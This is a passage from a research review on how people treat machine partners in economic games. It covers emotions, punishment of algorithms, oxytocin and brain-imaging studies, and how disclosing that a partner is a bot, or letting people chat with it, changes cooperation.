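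After the game, the players rated their emotions from 1 to 5. The table shows how closely first players' emotions were related to what happened in the game. A value of 0.54 means people who sent one standard deviation less money reported about half a standard deviation more guilt, and a value of zero means the emotion was unrelated to the event.

| First player's feeling | Person | Robot acting for a person | Robot acting alone |
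|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt about sending little | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Gratitude for a good return | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Anger about a poor return | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Contentment with high earnings | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Frustration with low earnings | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.33 |

People who sent little felt guilty if a person would have received the money, even when a robot acted for that person, but felt no guilt if the robot acted alone. Gratitude and anger depended more on who decided how much to return. They followed the returned amount most closely when a person had chosen it, and much less when a robot had, whether or not the robot acted for someone.

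People whose robot kept the money also felt little guilt about it. Returning less made second players feel guiltier when they decided for themselves (0.51), but there was hardly any relationship when a robot decided for them (0.10), although they profited in the same way. People who let a machine bargain for them may therefore feel less need to make up for an ungenerous outcome.

These results fit the evolutionary account but don't prove it. People could also know from experience that a robot can't be hurt and didn't mean to be kind. The results for contentment and frustration are a further problem, because under the evolutionary account both should be the same with every partner. Schniter and colleagues report no significant difference in either emotion, but both followed earnings less closely with robots. The difference in contentment between playing with a person and with a robot acting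 alone also narrowly missed significance (p = 0.059). People may have felt less involved when playing with a robot.

First players' anger averaged 1.72 after dealing with a person and 1.80 after dealing with a robot acting alone, so robots did not make people less angry overall. But their anger at the robot was less closely related to how much money it returned.

Schniter and colleagues expect the differences in people's emotional reactions to humans and robots to matter more when people deal with the same partner repeatedly. A reliable human should earn more gratitude than a reliable robot, and so build a stronger partnership. An unreliable robot might keep its partners longer than an unreliable human, because each disappointment causes less anger. Their participants played only once, so both predictions remain untested.

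### Paying to punish an algorithm

People treat machines most like humans when punishing them. *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm* (Eng and Yam, *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*, 2026) reports a series of experiments in which more than 6,000 people took part, according to Dolan's *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm* (2026). People treated unfairly by an algorithm got as angry as those treated unfairly by a human, and gave up their own money to punish it just as often. Similarly, Dvorak and colleagues found that people playing the ultimatum game demanded nearly the same minimum offer from ChatGPT as from a human.

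Punishing a machine may be less satisfying. In Eng and Yam's first main study, people had a weaker sense that justice had been done after punishing a machine than after punishing a human, but the next two studies reproduced only some of that study's findings. People were more satisfied that justice had been done if the machine afterward sounded hurt or promised fairer offers.

Research on punishment between humans helps explain these social responses. In experiments by Molnar, a behavioural scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, people wanted wrongdoers to know why they were being punished, and showed little desire merely to make them suffer. Some were willing to punish less harshly if they could explain their reasons. *Examining Consequentialist Punishment Motives in One-Shot Social Dilemmas* also cites evidence that punishment satisfies people more when they hear back from the wrongdoer.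 A machine that carries on as before gives no sign that it has understood why it was punished. A silent human gives no sign either, so some of the dissatisfaction with punishing a machine may come from the lack of a reply rather than from its being a machine.

Dolan suggests that organisations may need systems that can communicate accountability. This could help people whom a machine has treated badly, but it could also mislead them. A company could program its chatbot to sound sorry without changing the rule that produced an unfair decision, and customers might complain less while getting the same treatment.

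In standard evolutionary models, people punish mainly to deter future harm (Petrova, 2026, *Why humans punish*). Petrova reports that people in two very different societies wanted offenders to replace what they had taken and also pay an extra penalty. Neither aim makes much sense with a fixed program, which can't learn from a fine. Punishment can work on a program that learns from its results, or on a company that loses money when customers refuse its chatbot's offers, but people may not consider this when they retaliate. Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, treat what the public wants from punishing AI as an open question.

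Other studies found more leniency toward machines. *Algorithmic Discrimination Elicits Less Desire for Moral Punishment than Human Discrimination* (Xu, Yu and Peng, 2022) reports six experiments in which people were less eager to punish an algorithm for discriminating than to punish a human for it, because they thought the algorithm had less free will. The more human-like the algorithm was, the more they wanted to punish it. *A discriminating algorithm sparks less moral outrage than a human loan officer* (Dolan, 2026) describes another study, in which people were less outraged when an AI refused loans to minority applicants than when a human did. They were even more forgiving if they learned that the AI's bias came from historical data.

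The difference may lie in who was harmed. People who retaliated in Eng and Yam's experiments had been treated unfairly themselves, while those in the discrimination studies were judging harm to others. Someone who has just lost money to an algorithm may be too angry to care whether it could have acted otherwise, which a bystander can consider calmly. Discrimination is also a different offence from a stingy offer, and people may think a human who discriminates is prejudiced, which they don't think of an algorithm. To find out which explanation is right, researchers would need to compare how victims and bystanders respond to the same offence.

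### A mind that can act but not feel

Mind perception, the judgement of what kind of mental life another being has, is one possible explanation for why people punish machines about as readily as humans but give machines less. People judge minds on two separate dimensions. Agency is the ability to think, plan and act deliberately, and experience is the ability to feel things such as pain, pleasure and fear. Schniter and colleagues cite research in which people credited automated online sellers with agency but not with desires or feelings.

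People blame someone only if they think that person has agency, meaning the ability to choose. Pity, generosity and guilt depend more on experience, because they are responses to what someone else will feel. If people think a machine has some agency and almost no experience, they can be angry at its unfair offer yet see no point in giving it money. Punishing it should be somewhat unsatisfying, since it can't suffer, and a reply that sounds hurt should make the punishment more satisfying. Eng and Yam's results fit each of these predictions, though the evidence on satisfaction is mixed.

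The purposes of anger and guilt support the same conclusion. Anger is useful if the target can change how it behaves, whether or not it feels anything. Guilt protects a relationship with someone who can be harmed, so it serves little purpose when the partner is a program.

But people attribute less agency to machines than to humans. In Zhou and colleagues' pooled data, participants held machines much less responsible than humans, and Xu and colleagues' participants doubted that algorithms had free will. If punishment depended only on perceived agency, people would punish machines somewhat less often than humans. Perhaps perceiving a little agency is enough to make people angry, or perhaps they retaliate for a reason unrelated to minds.

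People might reject unfair offers from machines because they dislike earning less than the other player. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, someone who accepts $2 out of $10 is $6 behind, so her satisfaction is 2 − 6α, where α measures how much she dislikes being behind. If she refuses, both players get nothing and her satisfaction is zero. She should refuse whenever α is above one third, whatever she thinks of the other player's mind. Von Schenk and colleagues found that people disliked being behind a machine about as much as being behind a person, but hardly minded being ahead of a machine unless someone received its earnings. These preferences alone would lead people to punish machines as much as they punish other people, but to be less generous to them.

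Experimenters could separate the two explanations by letting people pay $1 to reduce an unfair machine's earnings by $1. The gap between them would stay the same, so anyone who still paid would have a motive other than catching up. Experimenters could also vary how much the machine seems to feel. If the mind-perception explanation is right, people should give more to a chatbot that convincingly describes its feelings, and feel guiltier about cheating it. If people only dislike being behind, those descriptions should make no difference.

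## What do hormones and brain activity show?

Studies of hormones and brain activity suggest that people treat human-like machines as social partners, though less than they do other people. Biological measurements could reveal social reactions that people don't notice or won't admit to. But many hormone results have failed to replicate, and most patterns of brain activity have more than one explanation.

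### Does oxytocin make people trust one another?

Most of the hormone research concerns oxytocin, which the brain produces. It plays a part in childbirth and breastfeeding and promotes social attachment in several mammals, according to *Oxytocin-Trust Link in Oxytocin-Sensitive Participants and Those Without Autistic Traits*. Researchers usually give it as a nasal spray and compare its effects with those of a placebo spray.

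Kosfeld and colleagues made the hormone famous with *Oxytocin Increases Trust in Humans* (2005). They had 58 men make the first move in a trust game. Each man had 12 units of money and could send 0, 4, 8 or 12 of them to a partner. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the partner chose how much to return. Men who had taken oxytocin sent 17% more on average than men who had taken a placebo, and 45% of them sent everything, compared with 21% on placebo. In another version, the amount returned was random, and oxytocin made no difference to how much men sent. The hormone therefore seemed to increase trust in people rather than willingness to take risks.

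The evidence was weaker than its fame suggests, because the difference in average transfers was significant only with a one-tailed test. According to *Oxytocin—a social peptide?*, six studies had failed to replicate the result by 2015. Researchers have also tested oxytocin with the envelope task, in which participants put confidential information in an envelope and trust is measured by how open they leave it. An early experiment found a very large effect, but Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues (2015), in *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust*, repeated it twice and found no reliable effect. Their results rule out a large effect but not a small one.

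Small samples explain much of this. In a meta-analysis, Walum and colleagues estimated that the average study of oxytocin spray in healthy people had only a 16% chance of detecting a real effect. Suppose researchers run 100 such studies, and oxytocin has the predicted effect in 10 of them. They would detect about 1.6 of those effects, while a 5% false-positive rate would produce about 4.5 false findings in the other 90 studies. Nearly three-quarters of the positive results would be wrong.

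Declerck, Boone and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the 2005 study, therefore ran a much larger test, which they describe in the University of Antwerp's *What makes us trust another person?* They registered their hypothesis and analysis before collecting data, so they could not choose a hypothesis to fit the results. They gave oxytocin or a placebo to 677 men in Germany and Belgium. Some of the men first sat at a table in groups of eight, where they could see and talk to each other, then played with an unidentified member of their group. Others played from private cubicles without meeting anyone.

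The team expected oxytocin to increase trust most among men who had met, but it had no effect on them. In the anonymous condition, it appeared to increase trust among men who generally trusted others little. The team had not predicted this and advised caution.

Two later studies of that exception had conflicting results. Vogt, Bengart and colleagues (2025), in *Oxytocin increases trust in humans with a low disposition to trust*, tested it as a hypothesis fixed in advance. According to the University of Zurich's *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust*, they recruited 359 men with low trust scores, and those who took oxytocin sent about 15% more money to an anonymous stranger. But Kroll, Schruers and colleagues (2026), in *Absence of a meaningful effect of intranasal oxytocin on trusting behavior*, found no effect among 211 people and no sign that oxytocin's effect depended on how trusting they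 were. When they added data from 321 people in Declerck and colleagues' study, any average effect was too small to interest most laboratories.

Both results could be correct. An effect confined to distrustful men would shrink in an average over everyone, and a study of 211 people could easily miss the difference between trusting and distrustful participants. But Vogt and colleagues' new sample included no trusting men, so it cannot show that oxytocin works only on distrustful ones. At most, oxytocin has a modest effect on some men in anonymous games, and a small experiment that finds a larger effect on trust in machines probably overestimates it.

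### Oxytocin and human-like machines

In 2017, de Visser and colleagues used oxytocin to test when people trust a machine the way they trust a person. If the hormone affects trust only in social partners, a machine that people trust more after taking oxytocin must seem at least partly social to them. The team had 84 men solve pattern-recognition problems with advice from automated agents, which ranged from a plain computer to an animated avatar to an agent that looked human.

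Men who took the placebo trusted an agent less the more human-like it was. Oxytocin barely changed how men treated the least and most human-like agents, but it increased their trust in the avatar, made them follow its advice more often and improved their performance with it. De Visser and colleagues concluded that oxytocin increases people's affinity for a machine's social features.

The effect should then have been largest with the most human-like agent, but it was not. This makes sense if oxytocin matters only when a partner is ambiguous, but that is an additional assumption, and it fits poorly with the original claim that oxytocin increases trust between people. The three improvements with the avatar are also not three separate confirmations, since anyone who follows good advice more often will perform better. If half the men took oxytocin, a simple comparison of the two groups needed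 a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of detecting it, which is a large effect by the standards of the later trust games. The study also measured trust as reliance on advice, not as willingness to risk money on a partner's goodwill.

Oxytocin might influence how people treat machines by making them see minds where there are none. Scheele, Schwering and colleagues (2015) showed 60 women short films of a triangle, a diamond and a circle in *A human tendency to anthropomorphize is enhanced by oxytocin*. In eight films the shapes acted out a story, such as a fight or a game of hide-and-seek, and in another eight they moved like bumper cars. The women described what they saw, and a rater who did not know which spray they had taken scored each description from 0 (no social meaning) to 6.

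Women who took oxytocin described the story films in more social terms than those who took the placebo, a difference of 0.56 standard deviations. The other films showed almost no difference (0.09). A computer count of social words gave similar results. Oxytocin thus seemed to strengthen an impression that the story films already gave, rather than make everything look alive.

The evidence is only moderately strong (p = 0.04 for the scores on the story films). Scheele and colleagues also found that women in the placebo group with more natural oxytocin in their saliva described the story films more socially (r = 0.37). The correlation for the bumper-car films was not significant (r = 0.26). With 30 women, these correlations are too imprecise to show that natural oxytocin matters more for social scenes. The women also didn't interact with the shapes, so the experiment can't show whether a woman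 who sees intentions in a triangle would treat it any better.

### A robot with bad manners

In a more recent experiment, people's own oxytocin rose while they were losing trust in a robot. In *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) had 50 men talk face to face with Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot. A hidden operator controlled it from a script, according to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*. With half the men, Pepper made eye contact, gestured, nodded and said "uh-huh" while listening. With the other half, it spoke the same lines but kept still.

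Each man had three interactions with the robot, Pepper. They began with four minutes of small talk about, for example, travel or superpowers. He then chose the most useful of three items for surviving on a desert island, and Pepper argued for one he had not chosen. He also ranked five paintings and could change the ranking after hearing Pepper's criticism. In the third interaction, Pepper began to interrupt, make irrelevant remarks and give illogical reasons. The team recorded how often the men changed their decisions to match Pepper's suggestions, asked them how much they trusted it, and took saliva samples at three points to measure oxytocin.

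The men also wore a forehead sensor that used near-infrared light to track oxygen in the blood of the outer brain, an indirect sign of activity. Unlike a conventional brain scanner, it works while people move and talk. The team focused on two regions. Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when it messes up* that the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex monitors uncertainty and broken expectations, while the medial prefrontal cortex helps people infer what others intend.

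Pepper's bad manners cut its influence over the men's decisions by more than half, and reported trust fell sharply whether or not the robot was expressive. With the expressive robot, activity rose in both brain regions and became more closely coordinated between them. Men with more closely coordinated activity tended to have higher oxytocin, and those with higher oxytocin trusted the robot less and took its advice less often. The team did not find this chain of relationships with the motionless robot.

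Topoglu and colleagues conclude that the men reacted to the expressive robot's errors as they would to a person's rudeness, and that oxytocin was a sign of wariness rather than affection. This is plausible, but it is based on exploratory analyses with about 25 men per group. At that size, a correlation of 0.4 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.7. Pepper's errors also came in the last interaction, when the men may have been tired or bored. Additional analyses with the order varied gave results in the same direction, which the team calls small support.

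Press accounts of the study differ on whether people lose more trust in an expressive robot. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust fell "faster and more dramatically" with the expressive robot. Ayaz and colleagues, who ran the study, write that errors damaged trust in both versions and that expressiveness changed how the men's brains handled the errors. The evidence that rudeness reduces trust in a robot is therefore much stronger than the evidence that expressiveness makes the loss greater.

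### Stress, or a social warning?

Stress could explain the rise in oxytocin without any special social alarm. In *Touching the social robot PARO reduces pain perception and salivary oxytocin levels*, oxytocin fell in people who interacted with a furry robot seal and did not change in a control group. Those with the lowest levels after the interaction were the most willing to meet the seal again. Earlier research had found that stress raises oxytocin and relief lowers it, so the study's explanation is that people arrived somewhat stressed by the unfamiliar laboratory and relaxed with the robot.

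Stress could also explain the Pepper result, because a robot that keeps interrupting is stressful. The stress could raise oxytocin while the interruptions separately lower trust, so oxytocin and trust would be correlated even if neither affected the other. To test this, researchers could expose people to something equally stressful but not social, such as a loud alarm, or give them oxytocin before the robot starts interrupting.

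An experiment with human partners casts further doubt on the idea that oxytocin makes people wary. *Trust Games and Beyond* describes a 2008 study by Baumgartner and colleagues in which people played six trust games and then learned that their partners had kept the money about half the time. Those given a placebo sent less in the next six games, but those given oxytocin did not. The oxytocin spray thus seemed to protect trust after a betrayal, whereas men whose own oxytocin was high trusted Pepper less.

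Many researchers now think that oxytocin makes people more sensitive to social signals, good or bad, so its effects depend on the situation. *Context-dependent oxytocin receptor signaling* describes this shift in thinking. The idea could fit all these results, but because it allows oxytocin to raise trust, lower it or leave it unchanged, it is hard to refute unless researchers say beforehand which situation should produce which result.

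Measuring oxytocin is also a problem. *Does Oxytocin Increase Trust in Humans?* criticises the methods used to measure it in body fluids. Saliva samples are especially hard to interpret after a nasal spray because, as Scheele and colleagues point out, some of the spray may drain into the mouth.

The experiments also provide little evidence about women. Kosfeld, Declerck, Vogt, de Visser, Topoglu and their colleagues all tested only men, and Scheele and colleagues tested only women, all of whom used oral contraceptives. Researchers often test one sex to reduce hormonal variation and to make results comparable with earlier ones, but the sexes may react differently. Scheele and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which oxytocin led women to interact with non-living partners more as they would with humans. A result from young men at one university should not guide the design of a robot for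 a nursing home, where most residents are old and many are women.

### Brain activity with human and computer partners

Brain scans allow a more direct comparison between human and machine partners, because the same person can play with both. Most of these studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen throughout the brain. Researchers usually subtract activity during play with a computer from activity during play with a human, and treat the difference as the social part of the activity.

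In 2001, McCabe and colleagues compared brain activity in 12 people as they played trust games for money with a human and with a computer. The players knew that the computer followed fixed probabilities, so it had no intentions for them to work out. Seven players consistently tried to cooperate with the human, and parts of their prefrontal cortex were more active with the human than with the computer. The other five showed no reliable difference. McCabe and colleagues took this as evidence that cooperation depends on thinking about a partner's mind. However, with only five people in the second group, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

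Krach and colleagues (2008) added partners between the two extremes. Their participants played the prisoner's dilemma against a computer, a plainly mechanical robot, a human-like robot and a person. The medial prefrontal cortex and the right temporoparietal junction, an area above and behind the ear, were more active the more human-like the partner was. Both regions help people work out what others think.

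People can think more about a partner's mind without trusting that partner more. In de Visser and colleagues' experiment, men who took the placebo trusted more human-like agents less. The expressive version of Pepper produced the strongest prefrontal activity when it was rude. People may try hardest to understand a partner's intentions when they have reason to doubt them.

In 2003, Sanfey and colleagues scanned 19 people while they responded to offers in the ultimatum game. Unfair offers increased activity in the anterior insula, a brain region that also responds to pain and disgust. The increase was greater for unfair offers from a human than for those from a computer, and people rejected the human offers more often. Eng and Yam, by contrast, found that people punish an unfair algorithm as readily as a human. People may take offence at a modern algorithm more easily than they did at a computer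 in 2003, but Sanfey and colleagues' sample was much smaller, so Eng and Yam's result is better evidence about behaviour.

Rilling and colleagues (2004) scanned people playing ultimatum games and prisoner's dilemmas with humans and computers. The computers' decisions activated some of the same brain regions as the humans' decisions, including regions involved in understanding other minds, but usually less strongly. *Video games as stimuli in neuroimaging studies* (Blank, Klucharev and Shestakova, 2026) describes a study in which brain regions that respond to rewards were more active when people played a shooting game against a human than against a computer.

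### Why activity in a region does not prove a thought

It is tempting to conclude that someone whose insula responds to a low offer is disgusted, or that someone whose medial prefrontal cortex responds to a robot believes it has a mind. Neuroscientists call this reverse inference. Its reliability depends on how often other mental processes activate the same region. By Bayes' rule,

P(thought | activity) = P(activity | thought) × P(thought) / P(activity)

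Suppose a brain region is active in 80% of tasks in which people think about other minds and in 40% of other tasks. If a researcher initially considers the two kinds of task equally likely, seeing the activity raises the probability that people are thinking about other minds from 50% to only 67%. If the region were active in 5% of other tasks, the probability would rise to 94%.

The anterior insula responds to more than unfairness and disgust. In the studies that Blank and colleagues review, it responded to partners who defected and to unfair offers, including offers to someone on whose behalf the participant was playing. It was also active when video-game players were absorbed in a task of just the right difficulty. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was active in those players too, so its response to Pepper could reflect the effort of following a confusing conversation rather than a judgement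 that the robot had broken a social rule.

If people with damage to a brain region no longer respond normally to unfair offers, that region probably contributes to the response. Blank and colleagues cite research on patients with insula damage that supports the insula's role in perceiving unfairness. They also note that many of the scanning studies they review were small, so they may have missed real effects.

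Researchers can also record what people talk about in the scanner. *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) describes an analysis of 25 people who talked with a human and a robot in turn. The researchers separated sentences about thoughts and feelings from other sentences, and speaking from listening. This lets them check whether a brain region responds specifically to talk about minds, instead of inferring the topic from brain activity.

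### Is a computer a non-social partner?

Subtracting the computer condition from the human condition isolates social processing only if people don't respond socially to the computer. If they do, the subtraction removes part of the social response. Suppose social processing adds 10 units of activity with a human and 4 with a computer. The subtraction leaves 6, and researchers will underestimate the social response to both partners.

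Cogoni, Fiuza and colleagues (2023), in *Computer anthropomorphisation in a socio-economic dilemma*, tested this assumption with a roulette wheel, a partner that should be even less social than a computer. Forty-one men played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against each of three opponents, represented by pictures of a human, a computer and the wheel. The participant moved first in every round. All three opponents used the same program, which answered cooperation with cooperation 67% of the time and defection with defection 90% of the time. Everyone faced the "human" opponent first, and the order of the other two varied.

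| Opponent | Cooperative choices when the computer came second | Cooperative choices when the roulette came second | Perceived agency (1–7) | Perceived experience (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 13.1 | 11.7 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Computer | 12.1 | 13.5 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Roulette | 9.7 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |

The men cooperated about equally with the human and the computer, and less with the roulette. Cogoni and colleagues conclude that people anthropomorphise computers and that a roulette may be a better non-social control than a computer. The gap between the computer and the roulette was reliable only among men who had played against the roulette first, perhaps because the contrast made the computer seem more capable.

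A simpler explanation is that the men thought the computer could respond to their moves. Each player received €2 if both cooperated and €1 if both defected, while a lone defector received €3 and the other player nothing. Against the program, cooperating earned an average of €1.34 a round (0.67 × 2) and defecting earned €1.20 (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3). Against a real roulette, which ignores the player's choice, defecting always earns €1 more. A selfish player who understood this would cooperate with a responsive computer and defect against a roulette, without attributing human qualities to either.

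The men's ratings support this explanation. They rated the computer as having more agency than the roulette, but as no more able to feel and no more human-like. Cogoni and colleagues suggest that people may react socially to a machine during the game but deny it when asked to rate the machine. That is possible, but the men's choices alone cannot show it.

Cogoni and colleagues recommend telling participants how a computer partner makes its decisions, and this practical advice is still sound. Without a description, experimenters don't know what participants think the computer can do. Someone who knows that it chooses at random has no reason to reward or punish it, so any remaining response is easier to interpret.

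Even in scanning studies with the same program, people have treated computers and humans differently after particular moves. Cogoni and colleagues cite experiments in which men were slightly less likely to keep cooperating with a computer than with a human after both players had cooperated (80% against 89%), although a later study found no such gap. The men were also more likely to give a computer than a human another chance after being betrayed. These differences fit Schniter and colleagues' prediction that people feel less loyalty to a reliable machine than to a reliable person, and less anger at an unreliable machine than at an unreliable person. Cogoni and colleagues found neither difference in their own, smaller experiment.

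### Language models

Brain research with language models has so far concentrated on how people understand the models' words. The main question is whether people take the intentional stance, which means explaining behaviour by beliefs and intentions. *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (2025) cites earlier scanning research suggesting that language alone can trigger this stance if people are actively trying to work out who they are talking to. A chatbot might therefore prompt social thinking even without a face or a body.

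Irony can test whether people think a speaker has intentions, because the literal words are wrong on purpose. Someone who hears "lovely weather" in a storm will take it as a joke if they assume the speaker has intentions, and otherwise as a mistake. The irony study used electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical activity at the scalp, to compare people's reactions to remarks they believed came from an AI or from a person. People often accepted the AI's irony as deliberate, but they were more likely to see an ironic remark as an error if it came from the AI. Brain responses linked to noticing and reinterpreting the contradiction were also weaker for the AI.

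This agrees with the older studies, in which people responded to computers much as they did to humans, but more weakly. But nobody in the irony study had money at stake, and someone who laughs at a chatbot's joke may still keep all the winnings in a trust game with it.

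## Do disclosure and experience change how people cooperate with a bot?

People usually cooperate less with a bot at first when they know it is one. Experience overcomes this reluctance in some settings but not in others. In one experiment, the reluctance lasted through 50 rounds with the same partner. In another, people who met new partners every round came to prefer bots to humans, and labels identifying the bots helped them learn which partners were better. Conversation also helps, as people who could chat with a language model they knew was a bot cooperated with it at least as much as with a person.

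### Why repetition should help

As with direct reciprocity, cooperation can pay in a repeated prisoner's dilemma if the game is likely to last. In Karpus and colleagues' version, mutual cooperation earns each player 70 points and mutual defection 30, while a lone defector gets 100 and a lone cooperator nothing. Suppose that after each round there is a chance δ of another, and that both players use a strategy called grim trigger: they cooperate until the other defects, then defect for good. A player who keeps cooperating earns 70/(1 − δ) points on average. One who defects at once earns 100, then 30 in each later round. Cooperating is at least as good when

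70/(1 − δ) ≥ 100 + 30δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 30/70, or about 0.43.

Above this threshold, cooperation is an equilibrium, meaning neither player can gain by switching strategy alone. But always defecting is also an equilibrium, so players still have to guess what their partner will do. The threshold also doesn't depend on how much a player loses by cooperating when their partner defects, so it would be the same even if that loss were 1,000 points.

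Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024), in *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, use a stricter threshold that takes this risk into account. They rescale the payoffs so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0. If g is the extra gain from defecting against a cooperator and l is the loss from cooperating with a defector, they predict cooperation when

δ > (g + l)/(1 + g + l).

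In Karpus and colleagues' game, g and l are both 30/40, or 0.75, so the threshold is 1.5/2.5 = 0.6.

An example shows why the two thresholds differ. Suppose a player thinks her partner is equally likely to use grim trigger or always defect, and δ is 0.5, so games last two rounds on average. If she uses grim trigger, she earns 140 points against the first kind of partner and 30 against the second, for an average of 85. If she always defects, she earns 130 against the first and 60 against the second, for an average of 95. Cooperation is an equilibrium because grim trigger earns more than defection against a partner who uses grim trigger, but defecting earns more on average because she is unsure which partner she has. At a δ of 0.6 both strategies average 110 points, and above 0.6 grim trigger earns more.

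A player who has learned that her partner always starts by cooperating, and retaliates if she defects, runs little risk of cooperating while the partner defects. This is true whether the partner is a person or a bot. Experience with such a bot should therefore increase cooperation, and telling people whether their partner is a bot should matter only if it changes what they expect from the partner or how much they care about the partner.

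### An algorithm that learns to cooperate

Few algorithms can learn to cooperate quickly enough to play with people. Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, compared 25 algorithms across many kinds of repeated two-player game. Only one, called S++, performed near the top on every measure. It has a collection of ready-made strategies and switches between them as follows:

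1. S++ starts with a target for its average payoff per round.
2. It estimates the most that each strategy could earn and sets aside those that would fall short of the target.
3. It picks one of the remaining strategies and follows it for several rounds.
4. It moves the target toward what it actually earned, then repeats the process.

If S++ follows a strategy for m rounds and earns an average of R per round, its new target is λᵐ × old target + (1 − λᵐ) × R, where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how slowly the target moves. For example, if the target is 3, average earnings are 1 and λᵐ is 0.9, the target falls to 2.8. Some of the strategies follow a plan for sharing the gains, and some of these also punish a partner who departs from it. Another strategy protects S++ against the worst outcome, whatever the partner does.

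S++ cooperated well with copies of itself but not with people. When it played with a person, both cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds, though people did not cooperate consistently with one another either. Crandall and colleagues therefore added cheap talk (messages that are free to send and not binding). The new version, S#, announced its plans using a fixed list of messages and favoured strategies that matched its partner's proposals.

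In the final study, 66 people played three games with one another and with S#. Talk doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. Pairs of S# cooperated even more often, because S# usually kept cooperating once both players had started and usually carried out the plans it announced. Many people stopped cooperating with a partner who was still cooperating, which almost always reduced their own earnings, and a sizeable share broke promises. Crandall and colleagues estimate that if people had been as loyal and honest as S#, they would have cooperated with one another nearly as often as copies of S# did.

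The participants were not told whether they were playing with a person or a machine, and many could not work it out. The study therefore shows that a bot can persuade people to cooperate, but not that they would do so if they knew it was a bot.

### True and false labels

*Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) tested this with S++, the version that does not talk. The team recruited 698 people online to play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with one partner. Of the 350 with a human partner, 170 read that it was human and 180 that it was a bot. Of the 348 with a bot partner, 188 read that it was a bot and 160 that it was human. The false labels let the team separate the effect of how a partner plays from the effect of what people think it is.

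People cooperated 46% of the time with bots and 41% with humans, averaged over true and false labels of their partner. Cooperation with human partners declined over the game, while cooperation with bots, which used the S++ algorithm, stayed steady. But people cooperated about 10 percentage points less when they thought their partner was a bot, which cancelled the algorithm's advantage. They cooperated more with an undisclosed bot than with a human, but less with a disclosed bot through much of the game. The disclosed bot caught up only because cooperation between humans had fallen.

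Labelling the partner as a human or a bot made no reliable difference to cooperation in the first round, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a small one. In the second round, after accounting for the partner's first move, the odds of cooperating were about 1.6 times as high with a supposed human as with a supposed bot. People may have started almost equally willing to cooperate with either, then responded less generously to a supposed bot than to a supposed human who had made the same first move.

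Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found no sign that the gap closed over 50 rounds. Part of the reason may be that S++ adapted to how people treated it. Its payoff target started at the value of mutual cooperation and fell as people defected, and fell further when people knew they were playing with a bot. A lower target makes S++ less likely to try for mutual cooperation, which is a mild version of what Karpus and colleagues warned about.

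The team also gave 190 people a true label and advised them that, according to the data, people are better off treating the bot as if it were human. They cooperated no more than people who had not read this advice. The advice was probably sound, since people who cooperated more with the bot tended to earn more (r = 0.58). However, a correlation cannot show how much any one person would have gained by following it.

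### Algorithms that copy people or maximise profit

Experience widened the gap in Blonski and colleagues' online experiment with 1,847 people, run between September 2023 and January 2024. Each person played ten repeated games, each against a new opponent. Participants knew whether they were facing humans, an algorithm that imitated humans, or an algorithm that maximised its own earnings. In each game, the imitator copied the choices that one real participant had made in similar situations. The profit-maximiser had learned by trial and error against the imitator.

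With the payoffs in this experiment, cooperation is an equilibrium when the chance of another round is above 37.5%, and the stricter threshold is about 58%. The table shows how often people cooperated in the first round of a game, excluding their first three games.

| Chance of another round | With a human | With the imitator | With the profit-maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 41% | 26% | 10% |
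| 55% | 53% | 30% | 8% |
| 85% | 77% | 65% | 57% |

The imitator played much as people did, so most of the 11-to-23-point gap between the first two columns probably comes from participants knowing that they were playing an algorithm. The gap persisted in longer games. It was smaller when the probability of another round was 85%, but that difference could be due to chance.

The profit-maximiser never opened with cooperation in the two shorter kinds of game, so people were right to defect against it. In the longest games it always opened with cooperation, yet people cooperated with it 20 percentage points less often than with humans. This earned them 87 points a round, compared with 70 against other people. The algorithm earned 56, less than the 63 that the imitator earned in games of the same length. It had trained against an imitation of how people treat each other, and real people probably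 treated it worse because they knew it was a machine.

Over the ten games, cooperation declined faster with the profit-maximiser than with humans. It also seemed to decline faster with the imitator, but the evidence is weaker (p = 0.06). The instructions did not mention who received the algorithms' earnings, which the experimenters kept. Some participants may therefore have defected because they thought nobody would lose, as von Schenk and colleagues' results would suggest.

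### Promises and conversation

Other experiments suggest that a partner's behaviour can matter more than its label, especially if the partner makes promises and keeps them. *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2023) describes a six-round prisoner's dilemma in which partners labelled as AI or human could propose cooperation before choosing. When the partner proposed cooperation and kept its commitments, about 60% to 80% of participants did the same, whether the partner was an AI or a human. But a range that wide could hide a 10-point gap, the size Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found.

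Anwar and Georgalos provide stronger evidence that talking to a disclosed bot increases cooperation. People who played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with GPT-5.2 cooperated in 49% of rounds when they could not chat with it. A single chat before each game raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round added less than one percentage point. The share of people who played as if they had decided to defect whatever happened fell from 40% without chat to almost zero with it.

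One conversation may have been enough because the model rarely defected first and usually did what it said it would, so later chats were seldom needed to restore cooperation. People kept more than nine in ten of their own promises to cooperate, but carried out only half of their threats to punish.

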